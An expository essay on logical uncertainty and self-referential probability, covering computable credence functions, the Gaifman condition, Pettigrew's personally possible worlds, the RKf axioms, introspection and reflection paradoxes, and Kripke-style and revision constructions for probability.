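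We can read the completion as a credence function that gives 1 to the sentences it contains and 0 to the rest. An agent with these credences is certain about every sentence, so it has nothing to learn. Mercier and colleagues get intermediate credences by mixing several completions. For example, we could mix a completion built from PA and Con(PA) with one built from PA and ¬Con(PA), giving them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the agent learned a sentence that only the second completion contains, it would move all its credence to that completion. The mixture and its conditional probabilities are still limit-computable.

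Mercier and colleagues doubt that this is accessible enough to satisfy Putnam. At any finite stage, the machine's current guess might be far too high or far too low, and nothing it has calculated shows which. They compare this with statistical methods that are exactly right only for infinitely large samples. Scientists trust such methods on finite samples because they know how fast the error shrinks, but nobody can know that here. An agent acting on day t would be using a number with no known relation to its eventual credence.

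### Why no program can compute a coherent credence function

No other construction would let a program calculate every credence to any accuracy we choose. Mercier and colleagues show that one that did would also give us a program that lists a completion of PA, and Gödel's first theorem rules out such a program.

Suppose we had such a program for a coherent credence function P. Since P(φ₁) and P(¬φ₁) add up to 1, at least one of them is positive. We compute both more and more accurately until we can tell that one is positive, and we keep that sentence as ψ₁. The probabilities of "ψ₁ and φ₂" and "ψ₁ and ¬φ₂" add up to P(ψ₁), so at least one of these is positive too. We choose between φ₂ and ¬φ₂ in the same way, and continue down the list.

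At every stage, the sentences we have kept have a positive probability of all being true. A coherent function gives probability 0 to anything PA disproves, so PA cannot disprove their conjunction. The sentences we keep are therefore consistent with PA, and they answer every question on the list, so they form a completion that a program has listed.

The procedure only needs to detect positive probabilities. It never has to determine whether a probability is exactly 0, which might take infinitely many digits. The argument therefore needs only approximations that approach each credence from below, and Mercier and colleagues rule those out as well. They also rule out approximations from above, which are equivalent because an upper bound for φ gives a lower bound for ¬φ.

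### Learning only the simplest general truths

The full Gaifman condition leads to arithmetical truth, but we could ask for only part of it. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a finite calculation can check each case. It seems reasonable that someone who sees more and more cases succeed should become more confident, and that their confidence should approach 1 if the conjecture is true. Logicians call a sentence Π₁ if it has the form "for every x, G(x)", and Π₂ if it has the form "for every x there is some y such that G(x, y)", where a finite calculation can check each instance of G. Goldbach's conjecture is Π₁, and the twin prime conjecture is Π₂ because it amounts to the claim that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

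In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that even this limited demand creates a problem for a computable agent. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), which released their result, an agent that meets the demand and satisfies some plausible coherence properties must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences.

A self-referring sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program revises an agent's credences every day. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to this claim:

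"For every day, there is a later day on which the agent's credence in S is below 0.01."

S is a Π₂ sentence. Suppose it is false. Then there is a day k from which the agent's credence in S is always at least 0.01. This claim about k is a true Π₁ sentence, because we can check any given day by running the program, so the agent's credence in the claim approaches 1. But the claim implies that S is false, so if the agent respects the implication, its credence in S approaches 0 and falls below 0.01 after day k, which is a contradiction.

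So S is true, and the agent's credence in it falls below 0.01 infinitely often. If the credence converges, its limit is at most 0.01. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01. It shows that an agent that learns every true Π₁ sentence must be badly wrong about some Π₂ sentences. It doesn't show that such an agent would disbelieve the twin prime conjecture or any other familiar claim about numbers, because S is about the agent's own credences.

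Garrabrant and colleagues accept a different limit on learning because they think a good reasoner should avoid extreme credences in mathematical claims it has not proved or disproved. They would not want its credence in Con(PA) to approach 1 merely because no contradiction has turned up. They also reject the credence function of Hutter and colleagues because no computable sequence of guesses approaches it, a result they credit to Sawin and Demski. Their own proposal, logical induction, makes credences coherent only in the limit.

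### Worlds that the agent has not ruled out

Weights on completions cannot represent doubt about the digits of pi. To represent such doubt, we have to add impossible worlds. I. J. Good proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967 in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking 2012). Hacking discusses a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The standard theory would require this person to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize.

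*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds on Hacking's idea. A world is *personally possible* for someone if they have not yet ruled it out through experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. For example, a student who has just learned about truth tables may not have ruled out a world in which the logical truth ((p → q) → p) → p is false. As the student fills in the table and finds "true" in row after row, it seems reasonable for their confidence in the formula to grow.

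Pettigrew then returns to the Dutch book argument, in which a bookie exploits someone whose bets lose money in every possible world. The argument supports the usual laws of probability only if "every possible world" means every logically possible world. If it means every personally possible world, the argument supports the weaker rule that the person's credences must come from some set of weights on the worlds they have not ruled out. The probability of a sentence is still the total weight of the worlds where it is true, but the weights are now on personally possible worlds.

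Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the person has not looked at how it is built. Each sentence can be true or false, so there are eight personally possible worlds, and any three credences are allowed, even a lower credence in C than in A.

When the person notices that C means "A or B", four of the eight worlds are ruled out. The credence in C must then be at least as high as the credence in either A or B, and no higher than their sum. Pettigrew's example has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", which correspond to the weights in the fourth column below. The person then works through a truth table and finds that A and B cannot both be true.

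| A | B | A or B | Weight before the truth table | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | 0 |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The probabilities of the remaining three worlds keep their ratios and are rescaled to add up to 1. The credence in A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, in B from 2/3 to 3/5, and in "A or B" from 3/4 to 7/10. The person has learned a purely logical fact and updated on it as a standard Bayesian would update on an observation.

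Sometimes the logical fact needs its own sentence. In 1983, Daniel Garber used such a sentence to explain how a theory can gain support from evidence that everyone already has. Astronomers had known for decades about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein found that his theory of gravity implied it. Let H be the theory and E the anomaly. If a person is already certain of E, ruling out the world in which H is true and E is false changes nothing, because that world has no weight. Garber therefore adds a third sentence, "H implies E", in which the person can have an intermediate credence. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for H with the implication, 0.2 for H without it, 0.1 for ¬H with the implication and 0.4 for ¬H without it. The credence in H is then 0.5. Learning the implication leaves only the weights 0.3 and 0.1, so the credence in H rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

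### Who decides which worlds to admit

On Pettigrew's account, the set of admitted worlds depends on what the person has thought through, and a modeller has to describe that set correctly. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects that this account doesn't require anyone to be certain of anything, because for any logical truth, someone might not have ruled out the worlds where it is false. Pettigrew answers that different people have to be certain of different things. He has proved (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times while teaching logic, so he would be irrational to be less than certain of it, even though a beginner would not be.

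A harder objection is that omniscience might return in a new form. The account requires people to be certain of whatever is true in all the worlds they have not ruled out, and something might be true in all those worlds without their noticing. Pettigrew replies that this can't happen, because nobody can rule out every world where a claim is false without realising they have done so.

This is hard to accept for someone solving a sudoku. Each rule and each printed digit rules out some ways of filling the grid, and together they leave only one. Yet someone who understands all of them still does not know the solution. Pettigrew sketches a version of his account in which a reliable piece of reasoning rules out every world that conflicts with its conclusion. The solver would then have already ruled out every wrong grid and should be certain of the right one. Pettigrew does not commit to this version,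 and he could hold that the solver rules out a grid only after combining the clues. But then the set of admitted worlds records what the solver has worked out and cannot explain what the solver ought to have worked out.

Pettigrew can still criticise someone who never bothers to reason. Like Hacking, he uses Good's theorem on the value of information. Suppose someone can win $1 by naming a remote digit of pi. If they give each possible digit a credence of one tenth, they expect to win 10 cents by guessing and $1 by calculating. The calculation is worth 90 cents to them, so they should do it if it costs less than that. This also explains why Hacking's gambler can reasonably refuse an expensive calculation.

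However, the expected gain in Good's theorem depends on the person's own credences. Someone who is 99% sure the digit is a 7, for no reason, expects to gain only one cent from calculating it. If the calculation costs two cents, the theorem gives them no reason to check. The theorem can be an argument against laziness, but thinking will seem to offer little gain to someone with unfounded confidence.

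### Whether enough structure is left to learn from

Probabilities are easier to compute if we admit more worlds. For example, we can treat the truth of each sentence that is not built from shorter sentences with "and", "or", "not" or "if" as the toss of a separate fair coin. A program can then use a truth table to compute the probability of any sentence. But an agent with these probabilities gives "0 = 0" a probability of one half, and learning F(0), F(1) and F(2) does not change its credence in "for every x, F(x)".

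Mercier and colleagues suggest using impossible worlds, and want to avoid functions that ignore all the logical relations between sentences. They suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned A and learned that A implies B. The coin-tossing agent meets this requirement, so the requirement alone achieves little. Almost everything the agent knows about mathematics will have to come from the theorems it learns later.

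How those theorems change the agent's credences depends on the weights it gives to worlds, which its credences may not determine. For example, the person from earlier has credences of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4 in A, B and C, and has not yet noticed that C means "A or B". If all their weight lies on the four worlds where C has the right truth value, noticing what C means changes none of their credences. If they treat the three sentences as independent, noticing it removes the other four worlds and raises their credences to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Pettigrew's updating rule allows both responses.

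The order in which the agent learns theorems can also greatly affect its credences. Suppose the coin-tossing agent learns that A implies B₁. It removes the worlds where A is true and B₁ is false, which held a quarter of the weight, and its credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it then learns that A also implies B₂, B₃ and so on, its credence in A falls to 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten implications to 1/1025. Someone could cause this without telling the agent anything false, by choosing B₁, B₂ and the rest to be theorems whose proofs the agent has not seen. A implies every theorem, whether A is true or not.

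*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an online forum post, argues more generally that someone who chooses which implications to prove can push an agent's credence in a statement arbitrarily far down or up. It gives the real example of the axiom of choice. People may become less confident of the axiom when they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the same size. That seems a reasonable response to a surprising consequence, but the coin-tossing agent responds the same way to every consequence whose truth it doesn't yet know.

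*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a set of weights, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the problem. His construction gives every sentence a positive chance of being drawn. It draws sentences at random, one after another, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting infinite sequence.

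Eisenstat treats this sequence as the order in which the agent learns things. When the agent sees a proof of a theorem, it updates on the fact that this theorem came next, as well as on its truth. Suppose a sentence has a 0.001 chance of being selected and does not contradict anything the agent has seen. The probability that it comes next is then at least 0.001, so the agent's credence in it can't fall below that, however many implications someone proves. The chance of selecting its negation similarly keeps the credence from rising too close to 1.

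Eisenstat's agent also converges to a coherent credence function, so an agent can learn from proofs even when its worlds obey only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But its credences before a proof depend heavily on the selection chances we happened to choose. If the agent has learned a million digits of pi, and about a tenth of them are 7s, the construction doesn't guarantee that it will give the next digit a one in ten chance of being a 7.

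## When do beliefs about one's own probabilities become contradictory?

People often give probabilities to claims about probabilities. In an example from the *New Yorker* that Campbell-Moore repeats in *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 70% chance that later this evening the chance of rain will be 80%. An agent that reasons about its own or another agent's credences needs such sentences in its object language. If a program computes the credences, the language of arithmetic can already express them. For other credence functions, we have to add a symbol for probability and choose rules for it. Several rules that look harmless lead to contradictions.

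### One probability symbol for every sentence

Pr(φ) = r means that the probability of φ is r. The most cautious choice is to apply Pr only to sentences that do not contain it. Credences about credences then need further symbols, one for each level of a hierarchy like Tarski's. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that ordinary language has no such series of separate notions of belief or chance.

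We can also treat "the probability is at least r that ..." like the word "not", as an expression put in front of a sentence to make a longer one. This allows credences about credences to any depth, but it does not let us make general claims about sentences. For example, we could not express "Annie is certain that there is something Billy is unsure about", because it does not specify what Billy is unsure about.

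*Typefree probability* avoids both restrictions by using a single predicate that applies to every sentence in the language, including sentences that contain the predicate. The diagonal lemma then produces sentences about their own probabilities. Such sentences would be hard to ban, because whether a remark refers to itself can depend on the facts. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate, Smith, who says he has little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. If Smith wins the election, his remark was about his own confidence in that same remark, though he couldn't have known it.

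The simplest troublesome sentence is a probabilistic liar. Let π be a sentence for which PA proves

π ↔ ¬(Pr(π) ≥ 1/2).

So π is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below one half.

We might expect an ideal agent to know its own credences. An *introspection principle* makes this a requirement. In one strong version, if the agent's credence in φ is at least r, the agent is certain that it is, and if the credence is not at least r, the agent is certain that it is not. Campbell-Moore shows that no coherent agent can meet this requirement:

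- Suppose the agent's credence in π is at least 1/2. By introspection, the agent is certain that Pr(π) ≥ 1/2, which makes it certain that π is false. Its credence in π is then 0.
- Suppose the agent's credence in π is below 1/2. By introspection, the agent is certain of this, which makes it certain that π is true. Its credence in π is then 1.

This argument uses many requirements at once, for credences of every size. To find out which weaker combinations are safe, we need exact axioms.

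### The axioms of RKf

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, propose a system called RKf, short for "Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite". The name refers to Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave the standard axioms for probability in 1933. RKf starts from a theory of the rational numbers that includes PA, and it adds the following:

1. Pr gives each sentence a single probability, which is a rational number from 0 to 1.
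2. Pr(¬φ) = 1 − Pr(φ).
3. Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(φ and ψ). This is never lower than Pr(φ) or Pr(ψ).
4. If φ is a mathematical sentence that does not contain Pr, then Pr(φ) = 1 if and only if φ.
5. Once we have proved a sentence φ in the system, we may infer Pr(φ) = 1. This rule is called *Necessitation*.

Axiom 4 gives every sentence of ordinary arithmetic a probability of 1 or 0, so RKf does not describe an agent who is unsure about a digit of pi. For these sentences Pr works as a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem allows because Pr is not part of the language of arithmetic. The agent can be uncertain only about sentences that contain Pr, and about empirical matters if we add words for them. RKf therefore separates the problem of beliefs about oneself from that of unfinished calculation.

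Necessitation applies to sentences that contain Pr. Cieśliński and colleagues justify it by the traditional requirement that necessary truths have probability 1. They regard the principles of mathematics and of rational credence as necessary, so anything we prove from them is necessary too. An empirical fact, such as the colour of a swan, can be a premise without being an axiom, in which case the rule does not require the agent to be certain of it.

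RKf leaves out the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. Adding it would cause a contradiction. Let λ be a probabilistic liar with a threshold of 1, so that

λ ↔ Pr(λ) < 1.

Suppose Pr(λ) = 1. By the extra principle, λ is true, so Pr(λ) < 1, a contradiction. This proves Pr(λ) < 1, and therefore λ. But then Necessitation gives Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts what we just proved. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the original form of this paradox in 1960.

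A theory of truth must give up something plausible to avoid this paradox, but a theory of credence can avoid it without giving up much, because someone can be certain of a falsehood. Cieśliński and colleagues know of only one principle about credence that would rule out such mistaken certainty, which is that only necessary truths may have probability 1. That principle would also forbid certainty about even the simplest observations.

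Without the extra principle, RKf is consistent. Cieśliński and colleagues show that all its theorems are true in the ordinary numbers when we interpret Pr as a suitable function. They also show that RKf proves nothing about numbers that its background theory doesn't already prove.

### Being certain of one's certainties

Introspection for certainty alone is a much weaker requirement than introspection for every credence. It says that if an agent is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain:

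If Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that adding even this to RKf leads to a contradiction. The proof uses λ and one simple consequence of the axioms, that if an implication has probability 1, its second part is at least as probable as its first.

1. By the definition of λ, RKf proves that if Pr(λ) = 1, then ¬λ.
2. By Necessitation, the implication in step 1 has probability 1.
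3. So if "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 1, then ¬λ has probability 1 too.
4. By the introspection principle, if Pr(λ) = 1, then "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 1.
5. From steps 3 and 4, if Pr(λ) = 1, then Pr(¬λ) = 1. But a sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so Pr(λ) < 1.
6. By the definition of λ, this proves λ.
7. By Necessitation, Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts step 5.

Cieśliński and colleagues report a similar result for a form of negative introspection, which says that if Pr(φ) < 1, then the agent is certain that Pr(φ) < 1. To check this, suppose Pr(λ) < 1. Then the agent is certain that Pr(λ) < 1, and so it is certain of λ, which contradicts the assumption. This proves that Pr(λ) = 1. By Necessitation, the agent is certain that Pr(λ) = 1, and so it is certain that λ is false, which contradicts Pr(λ) = 1.

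Reversing negative introspection does not avoid the contradiction. Under the reversed principle, if the agent is certain that Pr(φ) < 1, then Pr(φ) < 1. Suppose Pr(λ) = 1. Since λ is equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1, the agent is certain that Pr(λ) < 1, and the principle gives Pr(λ) < 1. This contradicts the supposition, so we have proved Pr(λ) < 1, and therefore λ. Necessitation then gives Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts Pr(λ) < 1.

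However, Cieśliński and colleagues prove that we can consistently add the converse of positive introspection:

If Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1, then Pr(φ) = 1.

For λ, this rules out only a credence of 0, so a credence of 1/2 is allowed. If the agent were certain that Pr(λ) = 1, it would be certain that λ is false, but the principle would also require it to be certain that λ is true. So the agent cannot be certain that Pr(λ) = 1, and its credence in λ must be above 0. An agent that obeys the converse principle is always right when it is certain that it is certain of something, but it can be certain of something without being certain that it is certain.

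### Being certain of whatever is provable

Necessitation works on one proof at a time. It seems natural to state its effect as a general principle inside the system:

If the system proves φ, then Pr(φ) = 1.

Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this limit also applies to the principle about probability, even though a sentence with probability 1 can be false. No consistent system that extends RKf, and whose axioms a machine can recognise, proves the principle about itself.

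Their proof uses a self-referring sentence, but the argument also works with 0 = 1. If the system proves the principle, it proves that if 0 = 1 is provable in it, then Pr(0 = 1) = 1. It also proves that Pr(0 = 1) = 0, so it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in it. The system therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem, any such system is inconsistent.

For a reasonable system, the general principle should still be true. Someone outside the system can see that Necessitation makes the agent certain of everything the system proves, even though the system can't prove this about itself.

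Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a conditional version of the principle is consistent. In this version, the probability of φ, given that the system proves φ, is 1 whenever the condition has positive probability. For RKf, this version seems to be inconsistent. The probability of 0 = 1 is 0 under any condition with positive probability, so the principle implies that "the system proves 0 = 1" has probability 0. Since that sentence is ordinary arithmetic and does not contain Pr, it is false by axiom 4, and the system has again proved its own consistency. This argument would not apply to a theory of credence that left room for doubt about arithmetic, because such a theory would lack axiom 4.

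### Trusting one's own credences

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about trusting one's future opinions, called *reflection*. Under this principle, your credence in φ now, given that your credence in φ tomorrow will be a, should be a. For example, if you learn that tomorrow you will be 80% confident of rain, you should be 80% confident now.

There are well-known exceptions. If you expect to take a drug that will convince you that you can fly, you should not now trust tomorrow's conviction. But many philosophers accept the special case in which both credences are held at the same time, and van Fraassen thought this case was uncontroversial:

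Pr(φ, given that Pr(φ) = a) = a, as long as "Pr(φ) = a" has a positive probability.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this too is inconsistent with RKf. Suppose "Pr(λ) = 1" has positive probability. Conditional on it, λ has probability 1 by the principle, but also probability 0, because λ is false if Pr(λ) = 1. So "Pr(λ) = 1" must have probability 0. This sentence is equivalent to ¬λ, so Pr(¬λ) = 0 and therefore Pr(λ) = 1. Since we have proved this, Necessitation gives "Pr(λ) = 1" probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0.

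The original principle has this problem too, even when no drugs are involved. If an agent gets no new evidence overnight, it may have the same credences tomorrow as today. Trusting tomorrow's credences then means trusting its present ones, so the same argument applies.

The problem also arises when an agent trusts an expert rather than itself. Campbell-Moore considers an agent that defers to an expert in a weak sense: its credence in φ is at least 1/2 given that the expert's probability for φ is at least 1/2, and below 1/2 given that the expert's probability is not at least 1/2. Let F be a sentence equivalent to "the expert's probability for F is not at least 1/2".

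F is equivalent to the statement that the expert's probability for F is below 1/2. If the agent gives F a positive credence, its credence in F given that the expert's probability is below 1/2 must be 1, but deference requires it to be below 1/2. If the agent gives F credence 0, its credence in F given that the expert's probability is at least 1/2 must be 0, but deference requires it to be at least 1/2. A coherent agent therefore can't defer to any expert about every sentence, even an expert who knows the objective chances.

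### Why a true principle can fail as an axiom

Adding introspection for certainty to RKf led to a contradiction only because Necessitation turned a proof of λ into certainty about λ. That proof used the introspection principle, and Necessitation applies only to what we prove from the axioms. If the principle is true of an agent but is not an axiom, Necessitation does not require the agent to be certain of it or of its consequences.

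Suppose an agent's credence in λ is 1/2. The introspection principle requires nothing of the agent here, since the agent is not certain of λ. λ is true, because its probability is below 1, but a credence of 1/2 in a true sentence is not contradictory. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that their proof therefore does not rule out models of RKf in which the introspection principle is true for every sentence. The proof rules out making the principle an axiom, because the agent would then have to be certain of everything that follows from it.

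A modeller using the metalanguage could correctly state that the agent is always certain of its certainties. If the agent added this statement to its axioms and kept Necessitation, it would contradict itself. This resembles the case of PA, which cannot prove Con(PA), except that Con(PA) can be added to PA as a new axiom without contradiction.

No coherent agent can satisfy both positive and negative introspection, whether or not they are axioms. If the agent is certain of the equivalence that defines λ, positive introspection requires its credence in λ to be below 1, while negative introspection requires it to be 1.

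Campbell-Moore's result about experts also holds for every coherent agent, even without Necessitation. But van Fraassen's same-time principle is easier to satisfy if it is not an axiom, because it applies only to exact values with a positive probability. An agent can satisfy it for π by spreading its credence over infinitely many possible values of Pr(π), so that each exact value has probability 0. A principle about ranges of values rules this out.

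### Certainty about infinitely many sentences

Cieśliński and colleagues also define a stronger system, RKσ, which uses real numbers and adds the Gaifman condition for all sentences, including those that contain Pr. If F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on each have probability 1, RKσ guarantees that "for every x, F(x)" also has probability 1, while RKf does not.

RKσ is consistent, but it is omega-inconsistent. The proof adapts an argument about truth that Vann McGee published in 1985. Campbell-Moore gives a version for probability. Consider this list of sentences:

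- C₁ is "Pr(γ) = 1".
- C₂ is "Pr(C₁) = 1".
- C₃ is "Pr(C₂) = 1", and so on.

By the diagonal lemma, we can choose γ to be equivalent to the claim that at least one sentence on the list is false. The argument then has five steps:

1. Suppose γ is false. Then every sentence on the list is true.
2. Since C₂ is true, C₁ has probability 1. Since C₃ is true, C₂ has probability 1, and so on. Every sentence on the list therefore has probability 1.
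3. By the Gaifman condition, the claim that they are all true has probability 1. This claim is equivalent to ¬γ, so Pr(γ) = 0.
4. But C₁ is true, so Pr(γ) = 1, which is a contradiction. This proves γ.
5. Since we have proved γ, Necessitation proves C₁. Since we have proved C₁, it proves C₂, and so on.

So RKσ proves each sentence on the list and also proves that one of them is false. No proof reaches a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the sentences. But if the numbers are only 0, 1, 2 and so on, no choice of function for Pr makes all of RKσ's theorems true. The theorems can be true together only in a nonstandard model, where the false sentence's position on the list is not an ordinary number.

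Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as an outright contradiction. They say RKσ should not be trusted or used as a background theory for testing other principles, even though everything it proves about pure mathematics is true. They add that Bruno de Finetti and others had long doubted that credences must obey this kind of infinite addition.

However, the dropped condition is what allowed Hutter and colleagues' agent to become confident of a general law after seeing enough instances. Without it, an agent that follows RKf has no such guarantee for general claims about its own credences.

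### Settling probabilities in stages

The axioms of RKf limit what Pr can be without determining which function it is. We can say more from outside by starting with a set of possible worlds and deriving the probabilities from them. Campbell-Moore uses the example of an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour, and in each world the agent spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds it considers possible. If the ball is yellow, the agent puts all its weight on the yellow world. If it is blue or red, the agent puts 1/2 on each of the blue and red worlds.

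The usual rule for finding a sentence's probability is to add up the weights of the worlds where it is true. To find the probability of "the ball is blue", we check the colour of the ball in each world. To find the probability of "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2", we use that result. But we can't do this for π, because we would need to know its probability first. With a single world of weight 1, no answer works. If π is true there, its probability is 1, which makes it false, and if it is false, its probability is 0, which makes it true. Campbell-Moore shows that the usual rule also has no solution when there are finitely many worlds, or when the weights obey the infinite version of the addition law.

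In 1975, Saul Kripke dealt with the ordinary liar paradox by settling the truth of sentences in stages and leaving some of them unsettled. Campbell-Moore extends his method to probability. At the start, nothing is settled. At each stage, we settle whatever we can from the earlier stages, using these rules for probability:

- "Pr(φ) ≥ r" is settled as true if the worlds where φ is settled as true have a total weight of at least r.
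- "Pr(φ) ≥ r" is settled as false if the worlds where φ is settled as false have a total weight of more than 1 − r.

Suppose three worlds each have weight 1/3, and φ is settled as true in one, settled as false in another and unsettled in the third. Then "Pr(φ) ≥ 0.3" is settled as true. "Pr(φ) ≥ 0.7" is settled as false, because the weight for φ cannot exceed 2/3. "Pr(φ) ≥ 0.5" is unsettled, because it depends on the third world. So φ has a range of probabilities, from 1/3 to 2/3.

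Later stages never reverse what an earlier stage settled, so the process eventually stops changing, although this can take infinitely many stages. In the urn example, the first stage settles the colour of the ball in each world. The second settles that the probability of blue is 1/2 in the blue and red worlds, and the third settles that the agent is certain of this probability. All of these sentences get exact probabilities.

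To settle π, we would first have to settle "Pr(π) ≥ 1/2", and for that we would need some worlds where π was already settled. There are none at the start, so there are none at any later stage. So π remains unsettled in every world, and its probability ranges from 0 to 1. The sentence γ, which caused the trouble for RKσ, stays unsettled for the same reason.

Campbell-Moore then turns the result into an ordinary model in which every sentence is true or false. In this model, "Pr(φ) ≥ r" is true if the process settled it as true, and false otherwise. Since "Pr(π) ≥ 1/2" was never settled, it is false in the model, which makes π true. The object language also has a truth predicate T, which applies only to sentences the process settled as true. T therefore applies to neither π nor ¬π, although the modeller can see that π is true.

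This difference allows Campbell-Moore to save a form of introspection. The original negative principle says that if Pr(φ) is not at least r, then the agent is certain that it is not. This fails for π, because Pr(π) ≥ 1/2 is false in the model but the agent is not certain that it is false. Campbell-Moore restates the pair of principles with T:

- If T("Pr(φ) ≥ r"), then the agent is certain that Pr(φ) ≥ r.
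- If T("¬(Pr(φ) ≥ r)"), then the agent is certain that ¬(Pr(φ) ≥ r).

Both restated principles hold for every sentence if, in each world, the agent gives all its weight to worlds where it would have the same weights. The agent with the urn meets this condition. The restatement follows Johannes Stern's suggestion that a truth predicate should be used to move between a sentence and a claim about that sentence. Campbell-Moore notes that the positive principle is safe here even without T, but considers it unsystematic to keep only that principle.

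The restated principles require nothing of the agent about π, because T applies neither to "Pr(π) ≥ 1/2" nor to its negation. They are consistent because they do not require the agent to know about its own credence in the one case where that knowledge caused the contradiction. Christiano and co-authors instead keep exact probabilities and weaken introspection so that it covers only approximate values.

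Campbell-Moore's construction can also satisfy a form of the Gaifman condition that applies separately to the top and bottom of each range. Its main drawback is that it loses ordinary laws of probability. The probability of "π or ¬π" also ranges from 0 to 1 because neither half is settled, even though the sentence is a logical truth. "π and ¬π" has the same range.

Campbell-Moore also develops a version that gives logical truths probability 1. It represents the agent by a set of coherent credence functions instead of one range for each sentence. In the case with one world, the set could consist of a function that gives π credence 0 and another that gives it credence 1. This set is stable, although neither function is stable by itself. A credence of 0 would make π true, which favours a credence of 1, and a credence of 1 would make π false, which favours a credence of 0.

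The staged construction also depends on the outside description for its proof system. Campbell-Moore gives axioms for the construction and proves that, together with the *omega rule*, they capture everything true in all such models. This rule lets us infer "for every x, F(x)" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. It is needed to exclude nonstandard numbers, but no machine can check a proof with infinitely many premises.

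### Following a sentence through revisions

The revision approach keeps classical logic and exact probabilities, but lets the truth value of π keep changing. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed it for the ordinary liar paradox, and Hannes Leitgeb began to extend it to probability in 2012. Campbell-Moore took Leitgeb's idea further in the 2016 thesis, then wrote a 2019 paper with Leitgeb and Leon Horsten, *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*.

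In Leitgeb's approach, as Campbell-Moore describes it, the probability of a sentence is roughly the proportion of stages at which it is true. At each stage, we can set the sentence's probability to the proportion of earlier stages at which it was true, then use that probability to decide whether it is true at the current stage. If we start by giving π a probability of 0, the first eight stages are as follows.

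| Stage | Probability of π, from the earlier stages | Is π true at this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (starting value) | yes |
| 1 | 1/1 | no |
| 2 | 1/2 | no |
| 3 | 1/3 | yes |
| 4 | 2/4 | no |
| 5 | 2/5 | yes |
| 6 | 3/6 | no |
| 7 | 3/7 | yes |

From then on, π alternates between true and false, so it never gets a stable truth value, but its probability approaches 1/2. The sentence "π or ¬π" has probability 1 because it is true at every stage.

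If we take the limit of 1/2 as the final probability, then π is false, since its probability is at least 1/2. But π is equivalent to "Pr(π) is not at least 1/2", so the agent's credence in that sentence is also 1/2. The agent is therefore undecided about whether its credence in π is at least 1/2, even though that credence is exactly 1/2. This is a failure of introspection, but the agent's credences don't violate the laws of probability.

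A simpler sequence shows that a principle can be true of an agent without the agent being certain of it. Suppose that, at each stage, Pr(φ) is 1 if φ was true at the previous stage and 0 otherwise. Let the agent's final credence in a sentence be the long-run proportion of stages at which it is true, using a generalised average when that proportion never settles. "Pr(φ) = 1" is true at a stage exactly when φ was true one stage earlier, so the two sentences have the same final credence. If the agent ends up certain of φ, it is therefore also certain that Pr(φ) = 1, so introspection for certainty is true of the agent for every sentence.

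But the agent is not certain of this principle. λ alternates between true and false, so whenever it was true at the previous stage, it was false at the stage before that. At such a stage, Pr(λ) = 1 but Pr(Pr(λ) = 1) = 0, so the principle fails for λ. This happens at every other stage, so the agent's credence in the principle's application to λ is only 1/2, even though the principle is true of the agent's final credences.

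The revision approach does not satisfy the Gaifman condition. Campbell-Moore gives an example from Leitgeb's construction, which includes a truth predicate. Let δ be equivalent to the claim that at least one sentence on this list is not true: "δ is true", "'δ is true' is true", and so on. Suppose the sentences that count as true at each stage are those that held at the stage before, and that none count as true at stage 0. Then every sentence on the list fails at stage 0, which makes δ true. At stage 1 only the first sentence holds, at stage 2 only the first two hold, and so on. Some sentence on the list fails at every stage, so δ has probability 1. But each sentence fails at only finitely many stages, so for any n, the probability that one of the first n fails is 0.

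The sequence also has no final stage that settles what Pr means, since it can continue past all the finite stages. Campbell-Moore looks for later stages that sum up the earlier ones well, but acknowledges that it is hard to single out one interpretation as correct. A modeller who wants a single credence function has to choose one.

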